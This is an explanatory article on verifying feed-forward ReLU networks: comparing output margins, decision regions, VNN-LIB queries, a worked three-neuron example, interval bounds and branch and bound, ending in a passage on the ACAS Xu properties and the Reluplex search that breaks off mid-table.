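# Querying a neural network for where one output exceeds the others

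## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Neural network verification means proving statements about what a trained network does on every input in a given set. Many of these statements compare the network's output scores. A network that labels pictures produces one score for each kind of object, and the highest score determines the label. A network that steers a vehicle scores each possible manoeuvre, and the vehicle makes the one with the best score. To know how such a system will behave over a range of situations, an engineer has to know where in that range one score beats the rest. A program called a verifier, or solver, can work this out for all the inputs at once.

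### The network and its scores

In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a fixed sequence of layers and never loop back. The input is a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture or the distance and speed of another aircraft. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. It then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. The next layer treats these results as its own inputs. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, write a layer in a form that for ReLU becomes

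zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ), starting from z₀ = x,

where the matrix Wₖ holds the weights of layer k and bₖ its biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU, so its values can be negative. Those values are the outputs, or scores: f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on up to fₙ(x). Training sets the weights and biases, and verification takes them as given.

A linear piece is a part of the input space over which no neuron's sum changes sign. Each ReLU is then either "on" throughout the piece, passing its sum through, or "off" throughout, returning zero, so the network computes a single affine function there (a linear function plus a constant). A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2^N patterns of "on" and "off", although Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) note in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that far fewer occur in many practical problems. Exact answers can take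 a lot of computation because the number of pieces can be very large, and in the worst case the problem is NP-complete.

Absolute scores seldom matter to the decision. Add 100 to every output and the same one still wins. What counts is the margin, one output minus another at the same input:

mᵢⱼ(x) = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x).

Output i exceeds output j where the margin, fᵢ − fⱼ, is positive, with both scores taken at the same input. Suppose fᵢ ranges from 0 to 10 over some region and fⱼ is always one point lower, so it ranges from −1 to 9. The two ranges overlap almost completely, yet fᵢ is larger at every input. A verifier therefore does better to work on the margin directly than to bound each score and compare the bounds. This is easy with an affine last layer, because the verifier can subtract one row of weights from the other and treat the margin as an output.

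Some requirements concern the value of a single score rather than how it compares with the others. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, includes the rule that one score must never fall below −1,500. To turn this rule into a comparison, the example adds a layer with two outputs, the score plus 1,500 and a constant zero.

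### Five forms of the question

Every form of the question needs an input region C, usually a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For a picture, a common choice is the set of all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε.

| Question | In symbols | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does i beat j anywhere in the region? | Is there an x in C with mᵢⱼ(x) > 0? | Yes or no |
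| Does i beat j everywhere in the region? | Is mᵢⱼ(x) > 0 for all x in C? | Yes or no |
| Which inputs go to i? | Dᵢ = {x in C : mᵢⱼ(x) > 0 for every j ≠ i} | A set |
| How small or large can the margin get? | Minimum and maximum of mᵢⱼ(x) over C | Two numbers |
| What share of the region goes to i? | vol(Dᵢ) / vol(C) | A number from 0 to 1 |

The set Dᵢ is the decision region of output i. It is one kind of preimage, meaning the set of all inputs in C whose outputs satisfy a stated condition. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking lots, each filling a quarter of a square. The decision region of lot 1 is the part of the square where the first score is at least as high as the other three. Ideally this region would match the lot exactly, but a trained network may place the boundary slightly elsewhere.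 One can then ask whether the region covers at least a given share of the lot, such as 90%.

The largest and smallest margins are enough to answer both yes-or-no questions. Output i beats j somewhere if the largest margin is above zero, and everywhere if the smallest margin is above zero. (Both margins always exist because the network is continuous and the box includes its edges.) The margins also measure how close the two outputs are. Output i beats j everywhere whether the smallest margin is 50 or 0.001, but at 0.001 a slight change to the weights might reverse the result.

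A full description of the decision region Dᵢ contains more information still. If Dᵢ is empty, i never wins, and if it fills the box, i always wins. Its volume gives the share of the box where i wins, but the share alone is less informative. With a share of 99.999%, a rival could still win on a small set of inputs, and the share doesn't show where they are. If the box has some width in every direction, a share of exactly 1 rules out any input where a rival is strictly ahead, because by continuity the rival would also be ahead on a small neighbourhood with positive volume. Ties are still possible along a line or at a point, since these have no volume.

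### Winning everywhere, winning somewhere

A verifier cannot check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so it tests the claim that fᵢ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every x in C by searching for an exception. The claim fails only if C contains an input with fⱼ(x) ≥ fᵢ(x), so proving that no such input exists proves the claim. This search is an existence query. The solver returns SAT (satisfiable) if a matching input exists, normally along with the input itself, and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none does. When the query describes a failure, a matching input is a counterexample, and UNSAT means the claim holds.

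With more than two outputs, winning and losing have different logical shapes. To win among four outputs, the first has to satisfy a conjunction:

f₁(x) > f₂(x) and f₁(x) > f₃(x) and f₁(x) > f₄(x).

To fail, it only has to be caught by one rival, which is a disjunction:

f₂(x) ≥ f₁(x) or f₃(x) ≥ f₁(x) or f₄(x) ≥ f₁(x).

"Output 1 wins somewhere" is therefore a single query whose inequalities must all hold at the same input. They can't be checked separately, because output 1 might exceed output 2 in one part of the box and output 3 in another without ever exceeding both at once. "Output 1 loses somewhere" can be split into separate queries, one for each other output, so a picture classifier with ten classes needs nine. If all nine come back UNSAT, the right class wins everywhere, and a single SAT is enough to refute that. Splitting is often necessary in practice because many verifiers do not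 accept disjunctions, according to the documentation of Vehicle, a tool that translates readable specifications into solver queries.

MathWorks avoids the split by appending a few neurons that compute the highest rival score, using the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The network then has two outputs, the one under study and its strongest rival, so a single comparison covers all the branches. This makes the network slightly larger, with more ReLUs to analyse.

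### Ties, and systems where the lowest score wins

A definition must specify how to treat ties, and authors differ on this. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts an input as a counterexample when the smallest margin over the rivals is zero or less, so a tie is a violation. Zhang and colleagues define decision regions with ≥, so a tied input belongs to the region of every output that shares the top score. Deployed software also has a rule for ties, though often an accidental one. For example, the argmax function in the Python library NumPy returns whichever tied output comes first in the list.

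Negating a strict inequality also makes it non-strict. If the property is "i is above j", its counterexample is "j is at or above i". This suits solvers because a finite set of non-strict linear inequalities describes a closed set, one that includes its own boundary, and linear programming, which many verifiers use, works with closed sets. Ties usually occupy only the thin border between two decision regions, so the convention hardly matters. But in a ReLU network, ties can fill a whole linear piece. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is off and two outputs have the same bias, the two outputs are equal throughout the piece, and the share of inputs assigned to each depends on the convention.

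Some systems select the output with the lowest score. The original ACAS Xu networks work this way. MathWorks converts them by multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by −1, which reverses every comparison between scores, so selecting the highest score gives the same decisions as before. Readers of a published property of such a network have to check which version it refers to, because the output with the minimum score in one version has the maximum score in the other.

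### Why testing is not enough

Testing can refute the claim that i always wins by finding one counterexample, but testing alone cannot prove it, because a box contains infinitely many inputs and any finite number of tests leaves gaps. The gaps grow quickly with the number of input variables. In a box with ten variables, each running from 0 to 1, a region of violations 0.01 wide in every direction takes up 10⁻²⁰ of the volume, so a billion random samples would have about one chance in a hundred billion of hitting it. A grid of samples can prove the claim only if combined with a limit on how fast the margin changes between grid points, and that limit is itself a statement about all inputs.

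Testers do better than random sampling by following the slope of the margin downhill, but this can also fail. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at inputs chosen in advance and to resist attack everywhere else. They then searched for these planted counterexamples with projected gradient descent, which changes an input step by step to reduce the margin, using 1,000 random starting points and 5,000 steps from each. They also ran a second set of attacks, but still missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples. Violations are probably easier to find in ordinary networks, which are not trained to hide them, but the result is clear evidence that a long and competent search can find nothing when a violation exists.

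### Sound, complete and exact

A method is sound if it never declares a property true when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines correctly whether the property holds. Liu and colleagues require that a complete method never return "unknown" and that it report a violation only when one exists.

Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. They replace the network with a relaxation, a simpler description that covers everything the network can do and possibly more. Suppose the smallest true margin over a region is 0.3. If the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.1, the margin is proven positive. A bound of −0.1 would be inconclusive, because the relaxation may include negative values that the network never produces. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, calls this a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the verifier cannot prove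 it. Branch and bound is a common remedy. It splits the region, or fixes a neuron as on or off, and computes a tighter bound for each part.

An exact method computes the true answer, such as the precise decision region or smallest margin. Bak and colleagues, for example, pass the whole input region through the network as a set, splitting it at each neuron whose sum can take either sign. The resulting sets together contain every possible output and nothing else. A complete method doesn't always need the exact value, since any lower bound above zero proves that the smallest margin is positive. But complete methods are only sure to give an answer if they have enough time, and Bak and colleagues report that complete tools can run for days on small networks without producing a result.

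A program may also be unsound even if the method it implements is sound. When Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their networks, versions of three of them (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou) reported that they had proved properties for which a counterexample was known. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that made a wrong assumption about how certain layers average neighbouring values. Its developers have since fixed the fault. Rounding errors can also make a verifier unsound.

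### Writing the query down

The standard format for these queries is VNN-LIB. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives its grammar and precise meaning. The network is stored in a separate file, and the query lists conditions on its inputs and outputs. The query means "Is there an input that makes all these conditions true together?"

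Take an invented thermostat. Its network has two inputs, temperature and humidity, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, and it scores three actions in the order heat, hold, cool. The designer wants "heat" to have the highest score whenever the temperature is at most 0.2, whatever the humidity. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network thermostat
  (declare-input X real [2])
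  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.2))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))

(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0])
            (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so Y[0] is the score for "heat", and each operator comes before the values it compares. The four assertions about X describe the box. The last assertion describes the failure, a cold room in which "hold" or "cool" scores at least as high as "heat". UNSAT proves that "heat" scores higher than both throughout the box. SAT comes with a temperature and a humidity at which it does not. To find out whether "heat" ever scores highest in the box, one would replace the last assertion with `(assert (and (> Y[0] Y[1]) (> Y[0] Y[2])))`, and SAT would then confirm that it does. The word `real` lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, although a computer will run it with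 rounded ones.

In VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, a specification describes the counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) states that a property counts as proved when its specification is unsatisfiable. People tend to think instead of the property they want to hold. For example, in the notation of DNNV, a tool for checking networks, robustness is a "for all" statement that every input within a given distance of the original has the same top-scoring output. A person or program has to negate that statement before it becomes a VNN-LIB query.

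*TorchVNNLIB*, a blog post on loading VNN-LIB files quickly, shows a file that limits two inputs and asserts that the first output is at least as high as the second. Under the competition's rule, this file is a search for one input within those limits that makes the assertion true, and UNSAT would prove that the second output is higher for every input within them. The post instead explains the assertion as a requirement that must hold for all those inputs, which is an easy mistake to make.

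## A three-neuron network answered by hand

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to analyse with pencil and paper, and all five forms of the question have exact answers on it. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, use the following one to explain how to repair a network by changing its weights. Its hidden neurons are

h₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
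h₂ = ReLU(x₁)
h₃ = ReLU(x₂)

and its two outputs are

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ + h₃
y₂ = 1 − h₂ − h₃.

The margin is

m = y₁ − y₂ = h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃ − 1.

The input region is the square where x₁ and x₂ both range from −1 to 1. At the point (0.6, 0.6), for example, the first neuron's sum is −0.5, so h₁ = 0, while h₂ and h₃ are both 0.6. The outputs are y₁ = 1.2 and y₂ = −0.2, so y₁ exceeds y₂ by 1.4.

### Seven pieces, not eight

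Hidden neuron h₁ switches between on and off along the line x₂ = x₁ + 0.5, h₂ along x₁ = 0, and h₃ along x₂ = 0. Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 combinations of on and off, known as activation patterns, but the lines cut the square into only seven pieces. The missing pattern has h₁ and h₂ on and h₃ off. It would need x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₂ > x₁ + 0.5, which is impossible.

No choice of weights could have produced more than seven pieces. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) cites a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky that n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is 7 for three lines. A single layer of 50 neurons with two inputs has at most 1,276 regions, compared with about 10¹⁵ conceivable patterns. The limit rises steeply with the number of inputs, and three neurons with three inputs can produce all eight patterns.

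Neurons in later layers switch along bent lines, because their inputs have already passed through a ReLU. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network whose first layer has three neurons, which cut the plane into seven regions along three lines. A neuron in the second layer adds a boundary that bends wherever it crosses one of those lines. This boundary passes through six of the seven regions and splits each in two, making 13 regions in total. Unless the weights are degenerate, crossing any one boundary changes the state of exactly one neuron.

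In the three-neuron network each activation pattern has its own formula for the outputs, so there are seven patterns and seven formulas. Other networks can have fewer formulas than patterns. If ReLUs turn off an entire layer, for instance, many patterns can share one affine function, as *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) points out. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in the literature. Their small example has seven activation patterns but only three formulas. They also proved that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist.

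### Solving the comparison piece by piece

Inside a piece, each neuron either always equals its sum or always equals zero, so the margin can be written without ReLUs. For instance, h₁ = 0, h₂ = x₁ and h₃ = x₂ where both inputs are positive and x₂ is at most x₁ + 0.5. The margin there is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, which is zero or more when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5. The same substitution works in the other six pieces.

| h₁, h₂, h₃ | Piece of the square | Margin | Where y₁ ≥ y₂ |
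|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > x₁ + 0.5 | x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 | Everywhere |
| off, on, on | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 |
| on, off, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₂ > x₁ + 0.5 | 3x₂ − x₁ − 1.5 | 3x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1.5 |
| off, off, on | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5 | 2x₂ − 1 | Only at the corner (0, 0.5), a tie |
| off, on, off | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 2x₁ − 1 | x₁ ≥ 0.5 |
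| on, off, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₂ > x₁ + 0.5 | x₂ − x₁ − 1.5 | Nowhere |
| off, off, off | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.5 | −1 | Nowhere |

Grouping the pieces by the signs of the inputs shortens the answer. Where both inputs are positive, y₁ ≥ y₂ when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5. The all-on piece satisfies this because x₂ exceeds 0.5 there. Where only x₂ is positive, the condition is 3x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1.5, and where only x₁ is positive, it is x₁ ≥ 0.5. Where neither is positive, y₂ is always higher.

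The boundary between the two decision regions starts on the left edge of the square at (−1, 1/6), rises to (0, 0.5), falls to (0.5, 0) and then drops straight down to (0.5, −1). It is straight within each piece and bends only where a neuron switches.

The region where y₁ wins is not convex, so a straight line between two of its points can leave it. The corners (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both go to y₁, with margins of 2.5 and 1, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), y₂ wins by 1. No single list of linear inequalities that must all hold can describe this region. The region where y₂ wins is a convex pentagon, the part of the square where x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 and 3x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.5 (the outputs tie along the edges formed by these three constraints). It is convex because all three hidden neurons in this example have positive weights in the margin, which makes the margin a convex function, and the set where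 a convex function is at most zero is always convex. With weights of both signs, neither region need be convex.

Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same procedure for larger networks. They compute the pieces and the affine function on each, keep the part of each piece that satisfies the condition on the outputs, and take the union. The result is exact and consists of finitely many convex pieces, even when their union is not convex. The computation grows with the number of pieces, but they could still compute exact maps for an aircraft collision-avoidance network by looking at two inputs at a time.

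### The five answers

Output y₁ exceeds y₂ at some points in the square, such as (0.6, 0.6), but not at others, such as (0, 0). The inequalities above describe exactly the inputs where y₁ exceeds y₂.

The smallest margin is −1. It cannot be lower because h₁, h₂ and h₃ are never negative, and it equals −1 throughout the piece where all three neurons are off. That piece fills 7/32 of the square. The slope of the margin is zero there, so a tester who starts in that piece cannot follow the slope to find a win for y₁.

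The largest margin is 3, at (1, 1). One way to find it is to evaluate the margin at the corners of every piece, since an affine function on a polygon reaches its maximum at a corner. But the margin is also convex, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a box at one of the box's corners, so it is enough to check the four corners of the square. The margins there are 3, 2.5, 1 and −1. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this property of convex functions to build test problems for verifiers. The rival outputs in these problems are non-negative sums of ReLUs, so checking the corners is enough to know the right answer. Many of the neurons are close to switching, which makes the problems hard for methods based on relaxations.

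The shortcut does not work for the smallest margin. In the smaller box with x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1, y₁ is larger at every corner, by margins of 0.5, 2, 1 and 2. But the two outputs tie at (0, 0.5), in the middle of the lower edge.

The signs of the inputs divide the square into four unit squares. Where both inputs are positive, y₁ is the largest output except in a triangle of area 1/8, which leaves 7/8. Where only x₂ is positive, the boundary rises linearly from 1/6 to 1/2, an average height of 1/3, so y₁ is largest over an area of 2/3. That area is 1/2 where only x₁ is positive and 0 where neither is. The total is 49/24 out of 4, so y₁ is largest on 49/96 of the square, or about 51%. Ties occur only along lines here, so the tie rule doesn't affect this share.

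### How far an input can move

At (0.6, 0.6), output y₁ exceeds y₂ by 1.4. The local robustness radius measures how much the inputs can change before y₂ reaches y₁, which the 1.4 margin does not directly show. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines this radius as the threshold distance ε at which some input within ε of the starting point first violates the requirement. If each input may move by up to ε independently, the allowed inputs form a square around the starting point.

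For ε up to 0.6, the worst point in that square is its lower left corner, (0.6 − ε, 0.6 − ε). Both h₂ and h₃ are at their smallest there, and h₁ is zero, which is as low as it can go. The margin at that corner is

2(0.6 − ε) + 2(0.6 − ε) − 1 = 1.4 − 4ε,

which reaches zero at ε = 0.35, where both inputs equal 0.25. The radius is therefore 0.35. For any smaller ε, y₁ wins throughout the small square, and for any larger one it loses at the corner.

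The winner can change only if both inputs change. With x₁ fixed at 0.6, the margin is at least 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, whatever x₂ is, and the same holds with x₂ fixed at 0.6. Elsaleh and colleagues call a set of inputs "sufficient" if fixing their values guarantees the decision, and "minimal" if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. Here x₁ alone is a minimal sufficient set, and so is x₂ alone. Such sets serve as explanations of a decision, and a verifier can find them with repeated existence queries.

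Repeated queries can also find the radius of a network that is too large to solve by hand. In this example, ε = 0.4 fails because the margin at (0.2, 0.2) is −0.2, so a search could try 0.2 next. The smallest margin there is 0.6, and the query for a counterexample returns UNSAT. The query also returns UNSAT at 0.3, where the smallest margin is 0.2. At 0.35 there is a tie, so the query returns SAT if ties count as violations. These three queries place the radius between 0.3 and 0.35, and each further query halves the gap.

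On real networks, each of those queries can take a lot of computation. Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the radius around each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, to a precision of 0.001, and the ordinary search finished within the time limit for only 160 of them. They then stored the combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier had ruled out at larger radii. These combinations stay impossible at every smaller radius, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. With this change, the search finished for 185 images, and the average time fell from 316 seconds to 234. Troxell and colleagues avoid the repeated search by solving one optimisation problem for each rival output, which finds the smallest change that makes the rival equal to the leading output. The radius is the size of the smallest of these changes.

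### Bounding the margin without listing the pieces

*Learning to Split* (2025) notes that listing every activation pattern is infeasible for large networks. Most verifiers therefore start with a rough bound and refine it only where necessary. To illustrate, we can ask whether the margin exceeds 2.5 anywhere in the smaller box from before, where x₁ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.5 to 1.

The simplest bounding method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower limits to the sum of their upper limits. Multiplying an interval by a negative number multiplies both limits and swaps them, and a ReLU turns any negative limit into zero. The table below shows the limits these rules give for the whole box and for the two halves made by cutting it at x₁ = 0.

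| Quantity | Whole box | Left half, x₁ ≤ 0 | Right half, x₁ ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| h₃ | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Margin | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.5 |

The upper bound on the margin over the whole box is 3, so the margin might exceed 2.5. After the cut, the upper bounds on the two halves are 2 and 2.5, so the margin can't exceed 2.5 in either half and the answer is no. The true maximum is 2, at the corners (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1).

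The bounds on h₁, h₂ and h₃ over the whole box are all exact, but adding them introduced an error. h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ = −0.5, and h₂ reaches 0.5 only when x₁ = 0.5, so no input does both. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of x₁ as a separate variable, a flaw known as the dependency problem. Cutting the box at x₁ = 0 limits how far apart the two values of x₁ can be.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, show the same effect in a network that subtracts x + y from 2x + 3y, with x from 4 to 6 and y from 1 to 5. Plain interval arithmetic gives an output range of 0 to 22. Simplifying to x + 2y first gives the exact range, 6 to 16. Their verifier, ReluVal, therefore carries formulas forward instead of numbers for as long as it can. In their evaluation, this method removed about 86% of the error in the output bounds.

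Formulas help less when a ReLU may be on or off, because ReluVal then has to replace them with constant limits. Both h₁ and h₂ can switch in the box above, so ReluVal's first bound would still be 3. In the part of the box where x₁ is from 0 to 0.25 and x₂ is from 0.75 to 1, the network is linear. Plain intervals put the margin there between 0.5 and 2, while the formula x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5 gives the exact range, 0.75 to 1.75. The looseness of plain intervals builds up from layer to layer. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes interval bounds as the fastest and loosest of the main methods, and often useless on deep networks. Linear relaxations are tighter because they keep some of the relation between a neuron's input and output.

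### Choosing where to split

In branch and bound, a verifier discards any part of the region where the bound shows that no input satisfies the query. It returns UNSAT once no part is left, and SAT as soon as it finds an input that satisfies the query. An upper bound alone can only prove UNSAT, so verifiers also test individual inputs. If the question had been whether the margin can exceed 1.9, evaluating the margin at (−0.5, 1) would have given 2, which proves SAT.

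A good choice of split saves work. Elsaleh and colleagues split the widest input range at its midpoint, which here means splitting at x₁ = 0. ReluVal's rule also depends on how steeply the output can change. In this box the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of x₁ and 3 per unit of x₂, but the range of x₁ is twice as wide, so ReluVal would also split x₁.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) distinguishes cuts like these, called input splits, from neuron splits, which fix a neuron as on or off. The cut at x₁ = 0 is both, since h₂ switches there. Splitting on h₁ instead would have been less useful, because the interval bound on the whole box falls to 2 with h₁ off but stays at 3 with h₁ on. Splitting on h₃ would not help, because x₂ is at least 0.5 and h₃ is always on.

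Wang and colleagues prove that splitting the input ranges can make the bounds as accurate as desired. Dividing every range into N equal parts shrinks the error at least as fast as 1/N. But d inputs then produce N^d boxes, so halving each range once for a 784-pixel digit image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes.

Splitting the input box can bring the bound as close to the true maximum as desired, but that does not always settle the question. Suppose the question is whether the margin can exceed 2, its true maximum. The left half of the box has a bound of exactly 2, so it is settled. In the right half, any box that contains the corner (0.5, 1) and has width w in the x₁ direction gets an interval bound of 2 + w. This stays above 2 however often one cuts the box, so the search never ends. Fixing h₁ as off or on ends it in one step. With h₁ off, the margin in the right half is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and with h₁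 on it is x₁ + 3x₂ − 1.5. Neither formula exceeds 2 when x₁ is at most 0.5 and x₂ is at most 1. Neuron splitting always ends because there are finitely many neurons to fix, and once all are fixed, the margin is affine and a linear program can find its maximum.

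## Aircraft collision avoidance: can "clear of conflict" ever be the best or worst score?

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that helps them avoid midair collisions. ACAS Xu is a newer system for unmanned aircraft that advises on horizontal turns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined neural networks built for ACAS Xu. Among other things, they asked whether "clear of conflict", the advice to keep flying as before, could have the best or the worst of the five scores in situations where it should not. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified, and researchers still use these networks and questions to compare verifiers.

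### A 2 GB table and 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu computed its advice in advance, using a mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty, and stored it in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for an aircraft's certified computers. As a possible replacement, they trained a neural network to approximate the table, and later an array of 45 networks, which gives each answer faster. The array is an early prototype and needs less than 3 MB in total.

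Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft carrying the system, known as the ownship, and the other aircraft, the intruder. Five of them are inputs to every network:

- the distance ρ between the aircraft, in feet
- the angle θ from the ownship's heading to the intruder's position, in radians
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the ownship's, in radians
- the ownship's speed, in feet per second
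- the intruder's speed, in feet per second.

The other two quantities determine which network to use. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, for which the designers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. Each of the 5 × 9 = 45 combinations has its own network. For example, N₂,₃ is the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" (the second on the list) and a time of 5 seconds (the third value).

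Every network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, 300 in total, and five outputs. The outputs score the advisories "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

### Three requirements on one score

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Properties 2, 3 and 4 are about where "clear of conflict" ranks among the five scores.

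| Property | Situation | Input limits | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The intruder is distant and much slower | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; own speed ≥ 1,145; intruder speed ≤ 60 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest (worst) score |
| 3 | The intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; own speed ≥ 980; intruder speed ≥ 960 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest (best) score |
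| 4 | The intruder is straight ahead and flying away, but more slowly | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; own speed ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ intruder speed ≤ 800 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest (best) score |

Where the table gives no limit, the full range of the input applies. Distances go up to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles), and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The distance in property 2 corresponds to 0.6 on the networks' rescaled axis for ρ.

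Let c be the score for "clear of conflict" and s₁ to s₄ the other four. An input violates property 2 if

c ≥ s₁ and c ≥ s₂ and c ≥ s₃ and c ≥ s₄,

and it violates property 3 or 4 if

c ≤ s₁ and c ≤ s₂ and c ≤ s₃ and c ≤ s₄.

Both conditions are conjunctions, so one existence query per network is enough.

Ties are easy to get wrong here. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, states property 3 in two different ways. The formula in the text requires c to be at least as high as one of the other scores, so it holds even if c ties for the lowest. The code requires c to be strictly higher than one of them, so a tie for the lowest violates it.

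The regions are also narrower than their descriptions suggest. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn changes the heading by less than 3 degrees in that time. The region covers about one 40-millionth of the networks' full input range. A proof of property 3 therefore rules out a glaring error in a small region. It doesn't show whether the advice came early enough to prevent a collision, because that depends on the whole encounter.

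### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs. Simplex can find numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, or show that none exist. A ReLU network does not fit this form because max(0, z) is not linear. Checking each linear piece, as in the three-neuron example, is impractical when 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off.

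Reluplex instead represents each neuron by two variables, b for the sum that goes into the ReLU and f for the value that comes out. Linear equations connect each b to the f values of the layer before. The input limits become bounds on variables, and so do the comparisons between outputs. For c ≤ s₁, one can add a variable equal to c − s₁ with an upper bound of zero. The only conditions left over are the ReLUs themselves, f = max(0, b), and Reluplex lets the search violate them for a while. It proceeds as follows:

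1. Set every variable to zero. The equations hold, but some variables may be outside their bounds.
2. Move a variable that is out of bounds back inside, and adjust others so that the equations still hold. If no other variable has room to move in the direction needed, there is no solution on this branch of the search.
3. Once all the bounds hold, look for a neuron with f ≠ max(0, b) and change b or f to make them agree. This may push other variables out of bounds, in which case go back to step 2.
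4. If the same neuron has needed five repairs, split the problem into one branch with b ≤ 0, where the neuron is off, and one with b ≥ 0, where it is on.
5. Return SAT when all the bounds and all the ReLU conditions hold. Return UNSAT when every branch has turned out to have no solution.

The adjustment in step 2 is the "pivot" of the simplex method. At any time, each equation gives one variable in terms of others. Only those others can change freely, so the algorithm must rearrange the equation before it can change the variable on the left-hand side.

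Katz and colleagues illustrate the search with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Its equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, so y is the absolute value of x. The query is whether any x from 0 to 1 gives a y from 0.5 to 1.

| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
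| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
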